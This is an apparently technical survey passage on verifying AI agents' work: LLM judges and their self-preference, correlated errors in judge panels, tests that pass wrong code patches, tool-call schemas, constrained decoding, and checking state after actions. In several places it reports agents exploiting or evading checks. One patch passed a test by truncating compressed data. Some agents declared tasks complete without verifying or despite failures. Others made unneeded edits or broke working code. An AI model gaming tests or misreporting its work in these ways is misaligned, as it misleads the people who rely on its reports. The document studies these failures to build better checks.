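*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. A high approval rate for its own output isn't enough to show this, because the judge might be lenient with every model. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images, then having each model judge the wrong answers from all six. Each judge started with a fresh context that included neither the reference answer nor the name of the model that wrote the answer.

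On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the model had written it. These figures are adjusted for lenient judges and for errors that are hard for any judge to spot. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% of its own at the lower figure and 90% at the higher.

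A model can approve its own wrong answer even if it doesn't favor its own work. A judge with no better evidence than the author had must solve the problem again, and the same model tends to reach the same answer. Jin and colleagues tested this by hiding the proposed answer and having the model answer the question again. When its first answer had been wrong, the model repeated it or gave one compatible with it 79.0% of the time. Starting a new conversation, or asking the model to solve the problem before it sees the proposed answer, therefore gives much less protection than one might hope.

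Asking the model a narrower question helped somewhat. In one test, when the model's two answers differed, it named the smallest visible feature that would decide between them. A fresh call then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but also withdrew 12.1% of the correct ones. A fuller version passed wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

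The results were worse when the model used its own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds of answering and reviewing, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the judge. The loop corrected at most 6% of the initially wrong answers.

These are small models on a hard visual task, and on everyday images five of them accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points less often. The acceptance rates probably do not apply to a large model that reads a refund policy, but the mechanism might, because any judge that sees only what the agent saw can misread it in the same way. If the agent overlooked the word "not" in a clause, a second call to the same model may overlook it too.

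### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer might hope to cancel out such errors with a panel of different models, but Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes. That figure comes from a formula in survey statistics. Score each judge 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right, and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' scores. If *k* judges have equally variable scores, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k* times that of a single judge. For *n* independent judges it would be 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

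*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At the same correlation, five judges are already equivalent to 1.95, and adding more judges cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel of nine judges labelled 72.0% of the sentence pairs correctly, and its best judge labelled 71.8% correctly. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But a developer needs labelled examples to find the best judge. The judges averaged about 67.5% on the sentence pairs, so a developer without labelled examples would have done better there by using the panel than by picking one judge at random.

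Nothing Kohli tried made the judges much more independent. Changing the prompt's wording or the sampling temperature had almost no effect, and asking for written reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46. Judges from the same developer were only slightly more alike than judges from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, except for one unstable method that made results worse on some questions. Many of the sentence pairs are also ambiguous to people, which could inflate the figures, but even on pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

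More recent models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from a standard benchmark. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. By the formula for false agreement, when one such judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

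Weaker judges can make a panel's errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier models had less of a lead, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Developers should therefore test whole panels on labelled cases, because neither the members' accuracy nor the number of effective votes predicts the majority's accuracy.

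### The case for a model check

No program can verify a claim such as the customer's reason, so without a model judge the shop must have a person check it or leave it unchecked. Even a mediocre judge is better than no check. The model in the MATH-500 comparison passed a third of wrong answers, yet using it would still raise the share of right answers from 80% overall to 91% among those it approved. It would also reject 16% of right answers, which would then need another attempt or a person's attention.

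A judge may do better than that on narrow questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge checked medical answers against one criterion at a time, wrongly crediting 10.3% and wrongly refusing 6.8%. On science answers, it wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly refused 4.4%. The study measured these errors against the verdict of a panel of frontier models, so the figures omit any errors that the panel and the judge shared.

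Judges are also better than rule checkers at recognising the many forms a right answer can take. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that open-source rule checkers for mathematics often fail to recognise an equivalent answer in another format. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Longer rules can close some of the gap, but a free-text science answer has far more acceptable wordings than anyone will list. Across four configurations of common mathematics checkers, the share of equivalent answers accepted ranged from 54% to 95%.

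Some training systems let the rule checker accept what it can and send only its refusals to a judge. At the MATH-500 rates, if 800 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge would accept about 70 right answers that the rule checker had refused, but also about 67 wrong ones. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the refused answers. The arrangement makes sense only if the judge passes far fewer wrong answers than this, or if a false acceptance does little harm.

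A judge takes little work to set up. A developer can write a prompt in an afternoon, even for a rule that will change next month, whereas a program needs code for each rule and a data source to read. The strongest judges took more work to build. Naik and colleagues found their set of prompts through an automated search over 200 graded proofs and used another 400 to choose the final version. A shop that wants to know its judge's error rates also has to label a sample of real cases, as it would for a program.

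Replacing the model behind a judge's prompt with a better one may improve the judge without any code changes, while a program improves only when someone edits it. But better models usually improve the agent too, and its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A shop that upgrades its agent and keeps the old judge should measure the judge again on the new agent's output.

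The most useful thing a shop can give a judge is evidence the agent did not use. Suppose the agent decided on the refund after reading only the customer's latest message. A judge that also reads the earlier messages and the exact wording of the policy can notice that the customer first called the headphones "fine, just too big", which gives it grounds for a different verdict even if it is the same model as the agent. A judge that receives only the agent's summary of the complaint can check whether the decision follows from the summary, but not whether the customer ever reported a fault. Some judges can also gather evidence themselves by running queries or tests.

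## Checking code with compilers, type checkers and tests

Code can be checked by running it, unlike a shop's decision about a refund. An agent's *patch*, a set of changes to existing code, can go through the same compilers and tests that programmers used long before language models existed. A failure usually points to something specific, but a pass shows nothing about what the checks don't cover.

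### What each layer establishes

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent for a function that divides a refund equally among several items. Amounts are in cents, and the parts must add up to the total. The agent writes this Python function (an invented example):

```python
def split_refund(total: int, items: int) -> list[int]:
    share = total // items
    return [share] * items
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. It splits a €9.00 refund on three items correctly into three parts of €3.00, but it splits a €10.00 refund into three parts of €3.33, so the customer loses a cent.

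| Layer | What a pass establishes | Result for this function | A related fault the layer would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text is valid Python | Pass | A missing bracket |
| Type checker | The declared types fit together | Pass | `/` instead of `//`, which gives fractions where the first line promises whole numbers |
| Static analysis | The code has none of a list of suspicious patterns | Pass | Calculating the remainder and never using it |
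| Existing tests | Cases that worked before still work | Pass: one item gets the whole refund | Returning one part too few |
| New test for the change | The example in the request works | Pass: €9.00 on three items | Giving every item the full amount |
| Property-based test | A stated rule holds for every input tried | Fail: 1 cent on two items gives 0 and 0 | The lost cent itself |

In a property-based test, a developer states a rule, here that the parts add up to the total, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks it. An ordinary test that splits €10.00 across three items would also catch this fault, but only if somebody thought to try an amount that doesn't divide evenly.

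The rule can be too weak. A function that puts the whole refund on the first item satisfies it. A second rule, that no two parts differ by more than a cent, would catch that function. But if the shop wanted the refund divided in proportion to the items' prices, a function could satisfy both rules and still be wrong.

The first three layers check every line of the code without running it, but they detect only the kinds of fault they were built to find. Tests can check whether the function does what it is meant to do, but only on the inputs they try. Only a proof covers all inputs. In a language such as Java, the compiler performs the checks in the first two layers. Python does not enforce declared types, so a developer has to run a separate type checker.

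### From an error message to a repair

When a check fails, the harness can send its message back to the model, as LLM-Modulo does with objections to a plan. For the lost cent, the message would contain the call `split_refund(1, 2)`, its result `[0, 0]` and the rule it broke. A model that only rereads its code may again assume that amounts divide evenly. The loop ends when the checks pass or the model reaches a limit on attempts. *LLMLOOP* (2026) automates such loops for Java, using compiler errors, static analysis and test failures.

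Research on repair loops goes back to 2023, when Self-Refine had a model criticise its own output and Self-Debugging gave a model the results of running its code. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that repair often brought only modest gains over sampling new programs, and sometimes none, when both methods were allowed the same number of programs. It identified the quality of the feedback as the main limit on repair.

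İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the parts of the feedback in an experiment on 290 cases where a small code model had failed a task eight times. The model got four more attempts under each feedback arrangement, and a solution counted only if it also passed tests that the prompt did not show.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Its failed code | 8 |
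| Its failed code and generic remarks in the format of test feedback | 11 |
| Its failed code and facts from the test run | 26 |
| Nothing | 26 |

Showing the model its failed code again did more harm than good. Adding information from the tests made up for the harm, but starting over worked just as well. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of feedback. Other evidence is mixed. *Beyond Passing Tests* mentions a 2026 experiment in which repair used fewer tokens than fresh sampling, although the two methods used different sampling settings. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites work on competition problems in which repair over several rounds did worse because the models had misunderstood the problem. A developer can reasonably allow a few repairs and then start again from the original request. Both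 methods need tests, since fresh sampling also requires a way to identify the attempt that works.

The error message given to the model may not need much detail. In a Java experiment, *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) found no significant difference between compiler messages and simple feedback for repairing compile errors. Both did better than simulated human feedback.

A model that rereads working code can also break it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites two studies in which models broke passing code by revising it without running it or by editing it after a review. In another study, agents damaged correct work after someone told them it was faulty. The harness should run the tests before requesting a repair and after every edit.

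### Wrong patches that pass

The tests for SWE-bench Verified's 500 Python tasks come from the pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed the original problems. Developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fixes, so a different, incorrect fix can pass them.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django that changes the format of the text the function `escape()` produces. Another function, `urlize()`, reads that text, so it has to change too. One agent updated only `escape()` and still passed, because no test ran the two functions together. When Li and colleagues deliberately altered the correct fixes, at least one altered version passed the tests on 77% of tasks. That figure measures gaps in the tests, and agents don't make every mistake those gaps would let through.

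In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how many incorrect patches written by agents had passed the original tests. They had a model write tests for the code each fix affected, then write plausible wrong patches, then write further tests to reject those. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had wrong logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

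Some of the new tests were wrong too. On 53 of the 500 tasks, they required details of the *reference patch*, the project developers' own fix. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before the final count. Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited patches one at a time. An agent listed what the task required and wrote tests for the requirements that a patch seemed to violate. Each test had to pass on the reference patch, and a second agent discarded any test that checked for something the task did not require. The audit rejected 34.4% of 4,487 patches from frontier models that had passed the original tests, but the share varied widely between benchmarks. The last column below estimates *f*, the rate of false acceptance, by counting a patch as wrong if it failed either the original tests or the audit.

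| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed the original tests | Share of these that the audit rejected | Estimated *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 53.6% | 23% |

By this estimate, each of the five test suites passes about a quarter of wrong patches. The rejected share varies mainly because precision also depends on the agent, and the agents solve fewer of the harder tasks.

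On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS rejected 20% of passing patches and TestJack rejected 7.6%. The two audits examined different agents, and SWE-ABS takes the expected behaviour from the reference patch, which may include choices the task left open. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of the other benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only half of its rejections. For current models, the lower figure is probably closer to the true rate, though an audit can also miss faults.

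Some wrong patches exploit the test. One DeepSWE test checked only that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. A patch by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by cutting off the end of the compressed data, which made the snapshot an invalid compressed file. A test that opened the snapshot and compared its contents would have caught this.

Tests that come with a patch also need checking. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow code that coding agents had written and projects had merged. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they gave no evidence that the fix worked. The FrontierCode benchmark guards against this by running the agent's tests on the old code and requiring them to fail (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

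### Passing patches that maintainers would refuse

Project maintainers require more than working code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch. They also reviewed human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the patch.

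METR adjusted for this and still estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and newer models may write cleaner code. A patch can also do exactly what the task asks and still be hard to maintain, so the result does not mean that half of the patches were wrong.

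Tests are also poor at detecting unneeded changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A simulated automatic cleanup undid each edit and kept the reversal if the agent's own tests still passed. It removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but 43% of what it removed was needed, and about one patch in eight then failed the benchmark's tests.

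### Right patches that fail

A test can also reject a correct patch because it uses a different function name or error message from the developers' fix. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, others covered too little, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

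Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, repaired tests for tasks in 13 less common programming languages. A model attempted each task, a judge compared the attempt with the description and the tests, and another model revised whatever the judge found faulty. For 63 tasks the description didn't change, so they could run the same patches against both the original and the repaired tests. Patches by Claude Opus 5.5 passed the original tests 29.1% of the time and the repaired tests 67.2% of the time. If the repaired tests are correct, the original tests rejected at least 57% of the correct patches.

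That rate is probably far higher than a normal project would see, because Dobrovolskii and colleagues deliberately kept tasks with repairable defects that other benchmarks would have discarded. Opus 5.5 also helped with the final revision, which may have favoured its own solutions, although the pass rate of a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, doubled too. Deciding which tests are faulty is also hard. Two engineers who independently reviewed 65 tasks agreed little better than chance (kappa 0.15). The judges caught 49 of the 51 tasks that the engineers eventually deemed defective, but also sent half of the 14 sound ones for repair.

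SWE-bench Verified, whose tests people had screened for unfair demands, did much better. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 of its tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This screening mainly reduces false rejections, and SWE-ABS and TestJack still found false acceptances on the same benchmark.

To handle rigid tests, FrontierCode has a model adjust names and wording in the test, or in the code around it, to fit the agent's patch. The adapted test then runs as usual. Because the verdict depends partly on a model, an operator should keep a record of every change to the test.

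### Judging code without running it

Running a project's tests requires installing the project and its dependencies. A model judge that only reads the code avoids this work. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested how well such a judge can predict test results on 200 patches, half of which passed. The judge was also given the reference patch.

| How the judge worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
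|---|---|---|
| One call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the project freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring, with a required line of argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

In the last arrangement, the judge also had the test code, and it had to write down what each patch changed and trace every test through the code before reaching a conclusion. This helped more than free exploration but took about 40 steps per patch.

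One of a pair of Django patches called `format()`, and a judge reading the code assumed that this was Python's built-in function. Django defines its own `format()`, which expects a date, so the patch crashes. The structured procedure led the judge to look up the definition, but running the code would have revealed the crash without any reasoning. In the errors that remained at 93%, the judge similarly guessed what a library function did from its name or failed to follow a code path to its end.

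A deployed agent's judge would have no reference patch, so these figures are optimistic for that setting. They also measure agreement with the tests, so a judge that scored 100% would approve every wrong patch that passes the tests.

When a project has no suitable tests and a model must write them, a model-written checklist can work better than the tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing one of 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder at each SWE-bench Verified task. Choosing at random solved 39.6% of tasks, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%. Choosing with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49.0%. Choosing with a checklist, which the same model wrote after exploring the project and a judge applied without running anything, solved 54.2%.

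The checklists also flagged some patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. GPT-5 reviewed a sample of these flags and rated 54% as useful, most often because the patch didn't fix the root cause or handle an unusual input. It rated the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. A checklist can therefore help a reviewer decide what to examine, but requiring every patch to pass it would block too many good ones.

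Using both kinds of checker may work better than using either alone. *R2E-Gym* (Jain et al., 2025) tested two ways to choose among an agent's attempts: running model-written tests, and using a trained model to score patches without running them. Each method alone levelled off at solving about 42% to 43% of SWE-bench Verified, and the combination reached 51%. The tests often gave several candidates the same result, and style influenced the scoring model.

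### Setup cost and running time

Tests take little compute to run once a project is installed. Epoch AI, a research group, runs all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one 32-core machine, or about four minutes of one core's time per task. The installed projects take up 30 GiB.

Installation is the harder part. Dobrovolskii and colleagues started with 1,096 tasks whose descriptions and tests looked sound. An existing installation agent got a valid test run for 34% of them, and an improved agent that could also repair tests got one for 49%. A company that already tests its own software has mostly done this work, so the argument for judging code without running it is strongest for unfamiliar projects.

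Finding the gaps in a test suite costs more than running it. SWE-ABS spent $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened, and those tests can check every later patch for the same task. TestJack's full audit cost about $9 per patch on three benchmarks, based on Yao and colleagues' figures. A lighter version audited a few patches per task and reused the resulting tests on the rest, for about $1.40 per patch. It caught 72% of the patches that the full audit found faulty, but the full audit confirmed only half of the lighter version's rejections.

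### What to leave to a reviewer

Tests can settle a question about a patch if someone can specify an input and its expected result, or a rule that every result must obey. Other questions go to a person or a judge model for review.

| Question about the patch | What a program can settle | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | The build succeeds, and old and new tests pass | Whether the tests cover what the request requires |
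| Does it stay within scope? | Which files it changes, and by how many lines | Whether each edit was necessary |
| Is it readable? | Formatting and style rules | Whether the next developer will understand it |
| Does it match the intent? | Any examples in the request | What the requester meant where the request is silent |

FrontierCode divides the work in much the same way, and one of its tasks shows why readability needs a reviewer. The task asks for a single function that prints all warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of behaviour could detect the difference. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

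The programs should run first, so that nobody reviews code that doesn't work. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an industrial system that follows this order. It reruns the test that failed, has a judge assess the patch's quality, and then builds and tests the affected parts of the codebase. A patch that passes all three checks goes to the team that owns the test, with the results and a record of the agent's steps. The team can then concentrate on whether the patch does what they wanted and whether they are willing to maintain it.

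## Checking tool calls with schemas and reading back the resulting state

A harness can hold a patch while tests run, but a refund takes effect as soon as the payment system accepts the agent's call. Before sending the call, the harness can inspect only what the agent wrote. Afterwards, it can read the payment records. Checking the call against a schema takes the least work of any check before sending, but people can easily assume a pass proves more than it does.

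### What a schema guarantees

A *schema* states the form that data must have, in a notation that a program can test. In this invented call, a shop's agent asks to refund €80 for headphones, with the amount in cents:

```json
{"tool": "issue_refund",
 "order_id": "A-10427",
 "amount_cents": 8000,
 "reason": "faulty_on_arrival"}
```

| Rule in the schema | A call it refuses | A wrong call it passes |
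|---|---|---|
| All the listed fields are present, and no others | No order number | Another customer's order number |
| The amount is a whole number | "80 euros" | 80, which refunds 80 cents |
| The amount lies between 1 and 50,000 | −8000 | 18000, which refunds €180 |
| The order number is a letter, a hyphen and five digits | "my headphones" | A-10472, with two digits swapped |
| The reason is on a list of permitted values | "unhappy" | "faulty_on_arrival" for a customer who dislikes the sound |

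Every call in the last column satisfies the whole schema. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example from a test of calendar calls. Asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, a small model wrote a valid call with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema required only that the duration be a whole number of at least 1. It would also have accepted a start time of 47:80, because its rule for that field was two digits, a colon and two more digits.

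Published tools often come with much weaker schemas than this. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters of public web services. Only 7.5% had a list of permitted values, and only 15.2% had any rule that a program could test. Any other rules were written in prose for human readers. On one people-search service, a search returned 28,417 people when the caller wrote "vp", but no people and no error message when the caller wrote "vice_president". An agent that wrote "vice_president" could easily tell its user that no such people exist.

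When Li and colleagues sent slightly wrong values to live services, rules in a schema produced an error in all 111 cases, while rules stated only in prose led to silent failures in 44 of 61. The first figure is unsurprising, because a validator in front of the services enforced the schemas. The effect on agents is more informative. For one parameter whose description gave only examples of the permitted values, models chose a wrong value on 88 of 88 attempts. Once the schema listed the values, they made no such mistake in 89 attempts. (The researchers work for Monid, the company whose gateway carried the calls.)

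Schemas can also reject calls that have the right intent but the wrong form. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed how tools were presented, for example by merging several into one, and scored the same runs in two ways. The first method rejected calls that broke the new schema, and the second translated them into the corresponding original calls and ran those. With all the tools merged, the success rates of four Qwen models were 15 to 69 percentage points higher under the second method. In some other arrangements, rejecting the call and letting the model retry worked better. A harness can safely translate an old tool name into a new one, but it should not guess a missing amount.

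### Preventing invalid output with constrained decoding

The simplest way to use a schema is to let the model finish its call, check the call against the schema and return an error message if it fails. *Constrained decoding* enforces the schema while the model is writing the call. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, choosing from a list of possible next tokens with their probabilities. Before each choice, the decoder removes every token that would break the schema. In the amount field, for instance, it leaves only tokens that can form a whole number.

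Forcing tool calls to match the schema saves retries, but it also hides signs of a problem. A model that would have written "unknown" as the amount now has to write a number, so the harness receives a valid call even if the number is wrong.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema, and with constraints, all of them did. Two models had written the prices from a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and the constraint fixed every one. On a task that required both a web search and an email, the constraint did not stop the smallest model from calling only the search tool, because the schema allowed a single call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

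Constraints can also make answers worse. In Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, three models answered 200 school arithmetic questions, in five repetitions, under three conditions:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

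Asking for JSON, the notation of the refund call above, made little difference, and two models improved, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 to 25.3 points. Verma found no such loss on tool calls. Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and its share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote only valid calls, and the schema changed nothing; about 55% of their calls were correct with or without it. Mistral-7B also called a tool on more than half of the requests for which no tool was suitable.

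The result was much worse on the calendar test, where enforcing the format in the decoder, rather than asking for it in the prompt, cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. All the calls were valid under both methods. Ray attributes such losses to small models having little capacity to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time. However, 102 of the 104 wrong calls had only the duration wrong, so something about that field may explain most of this loss, even if Ray is right in general. In a smaller experiment with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct when the model solved the problem first and the answer was put into the required format afterwards, compared with 26.8% when the schema left room only for the answer.

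These are small models, and larger ones may lose less. The slowdown from constraining output is modest. Verma measured a slowdown of 1.05 to 1.27 times on a current serving engine. Chavan found that the tool XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and usually slowed generation by less than 4%, while another tool, Outlines, took seconds to prepare one and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%. Developers should test the model they intend to use with and without the constraint, and compare the number of correct calls as well as valid ones.

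Larger models also write valid output with wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but it got 79.8% of individual values right and every value in a record right only 46.9% of the time. The scoring was strict ("United States" was marked wrong where the reference answer was "American"), so some of these errors would do no harm, but a refund amount has to be exact.

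### Rules across fields and records

A schema checks each tool call by itself. Standard JSON Schema, a widely used notation, can require a card number whenever a refund goes to a gift card, but it cannot add up amounts or look up an order in a database. A few lines of ordinary code can check that the item amounts add up to the total, and can look up the order to apply the refund desk's rule that refunds on an order must not exceed the price paid.

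That rule catches the €180 refund on an €80 order, but the program needs current records to apply it. If the agent sends the same €80 refund twice quickly, both calls can pass because the records don't yet show the first refund. The payment system therefore has to check the remaining amount and record the refund in a single step that no other refund can interrupt.

Someone also has to write the rules. A developer can do this once for a shop's standing policy. When each request has its own conditions, such as "spend at most €500 in total, and only use the courier if the parcel is insured", a model may have to turn them into rules, and the program will then enforce any rules the model gets wrong.

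### When a model extracts the requirements

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a program and a model as checkers of this kind of decision. It used synthetic requests about IT access, finance approval and vendor onboarding. Each request had three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements, which were mixed in with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft. A model copied each requirement word for word and wrote a condition for a program to test, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Other model calls then chose the settings.

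The program and a model checker examined the same decisions, using the same list of requirements from the model Qwen3-8B. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, all from runs under simulated attack, the program caught 78.7% and the model checker 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the program raised 12 fewer false alarms than the model checker, a rate 42.9 percentage points lower.

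Chen and colleagues also let each checker decide whether a decision could go ahead. A flagged decision got one attempt at repair, and if the checker flagged it again, the pipeline refused it. These are the results without an attacker:

| Model | Checker | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Refused or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (48 tasks) | None | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| | Model | 17 | 9 | 22 |
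| | Program | 21 | 7 | 20 |
| | Program, given the correct requirements | 29 | 0 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-20b (36 tasks) | None | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| | Model | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| | Program | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| gemma-4-12b (36 tasks) | None | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| | Model | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| | Program | 28 | 6 | 2 |

For Qwen3-8B, the program raised the precision of acceptance from 44% to 75%, and the model checker raised it to 65%. The program didn't reduce the number of right decisions, while the model checker reduced it by four. The pipeline used 1.22 times as many tokens with the program as with no check, and 1.52 times as many with the model checker.

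The other two models rarely broke a requirement without the program, and adding it made their results worse. gpt-oss-20b failed to produce a usable list of requirements on 8 of its 36 tasks, and some of its other lists were wrong, so the program enforced the wrong conditions. The numbers are small, and the pipelines without the program also passed requirements on in a different form, so the program may not explain the whole difference. Still, before adding one, a developer should measure how often the agent breaks requirements without it.

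All seven wrong decisions that the program accepted from Qwen3-8B trace back to the list of requirements. On average, the model's lists contained 85.1% of the real requirements, and 70.4% of the items on them were right. A missing requirement can let a wrong decision through. The more common mistake was to record a preference as mandatory, which makes the program refuse good decisions. With the correct list, the program let no wrong decision through, as one would expect, since it then tested exactly what the request demanded. (The "signed" in the title refers to a digital signature that protects the list from later changes. It does nothing for a list that is wrong from the start.)

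A program can catch some extraction errors too. Chen and colleagues wrote one that searches the request for words such as "must" and "only". It stops the run if the extracted list omits a sentence containing such a word or marks a sentence without one as mandatory. On the recorded runs of all three models, it would have stopped 16 of the 17 wrong decisions and 5 of the 72 right ones. That is close to a best case, because one generator wrote all the requests in a few fixed sentence patterns. Real customers also write "I'd need it to be under €500", and the program's word list would have to cover every such variant.

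### Reading the state after the action

A tool call can pass every check before it runs and still not have its intended effect. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) analysed failed runs by office agents and found that 95.4% involved a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to a tool such as a calendar or an email account.

The agent's own report is weak evidence that the action worked. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents in the study declared completion in at least 99% of the runs that the researchers had altered in some way, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

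An accepted call is also weak evidence that the action succeeded. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) gave agents based on seven models 30 seconds per task to copy files between sites of a live storage service or delete them. In one set of 56 copying runs, 23 missed the deadline while the service was working normally. Some agents gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health signals showed no problem, but nothing changed at the target site, so the failure could be detected only by checking that site.

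But a single read of the state can come too early. A copy may still be in progress when the agent reports success, and a program that checks only then would reject work that is about to succeed. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore had their program read the state every three seconds until the deadline. It returned one of three verdicts: the goal was met in time, it was not, or there was too little readable evidence to tell. After a failure, the pipeline restarted the agent with the right identifier if the agent was at fault, and waited if the service was slow. A refund desk has the same problem when a bank transfer stays pending for two days, so its rule has to specify which status counts as done.

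The program passed a copied file if its size at the new site matched the original's, so a damaged file of the same size would pass. A refund check that only looks for a refund of €80 would similarly pass a run that refunded the customer twice. It should check for exactly one new refund, with the right amount, order and payment method.

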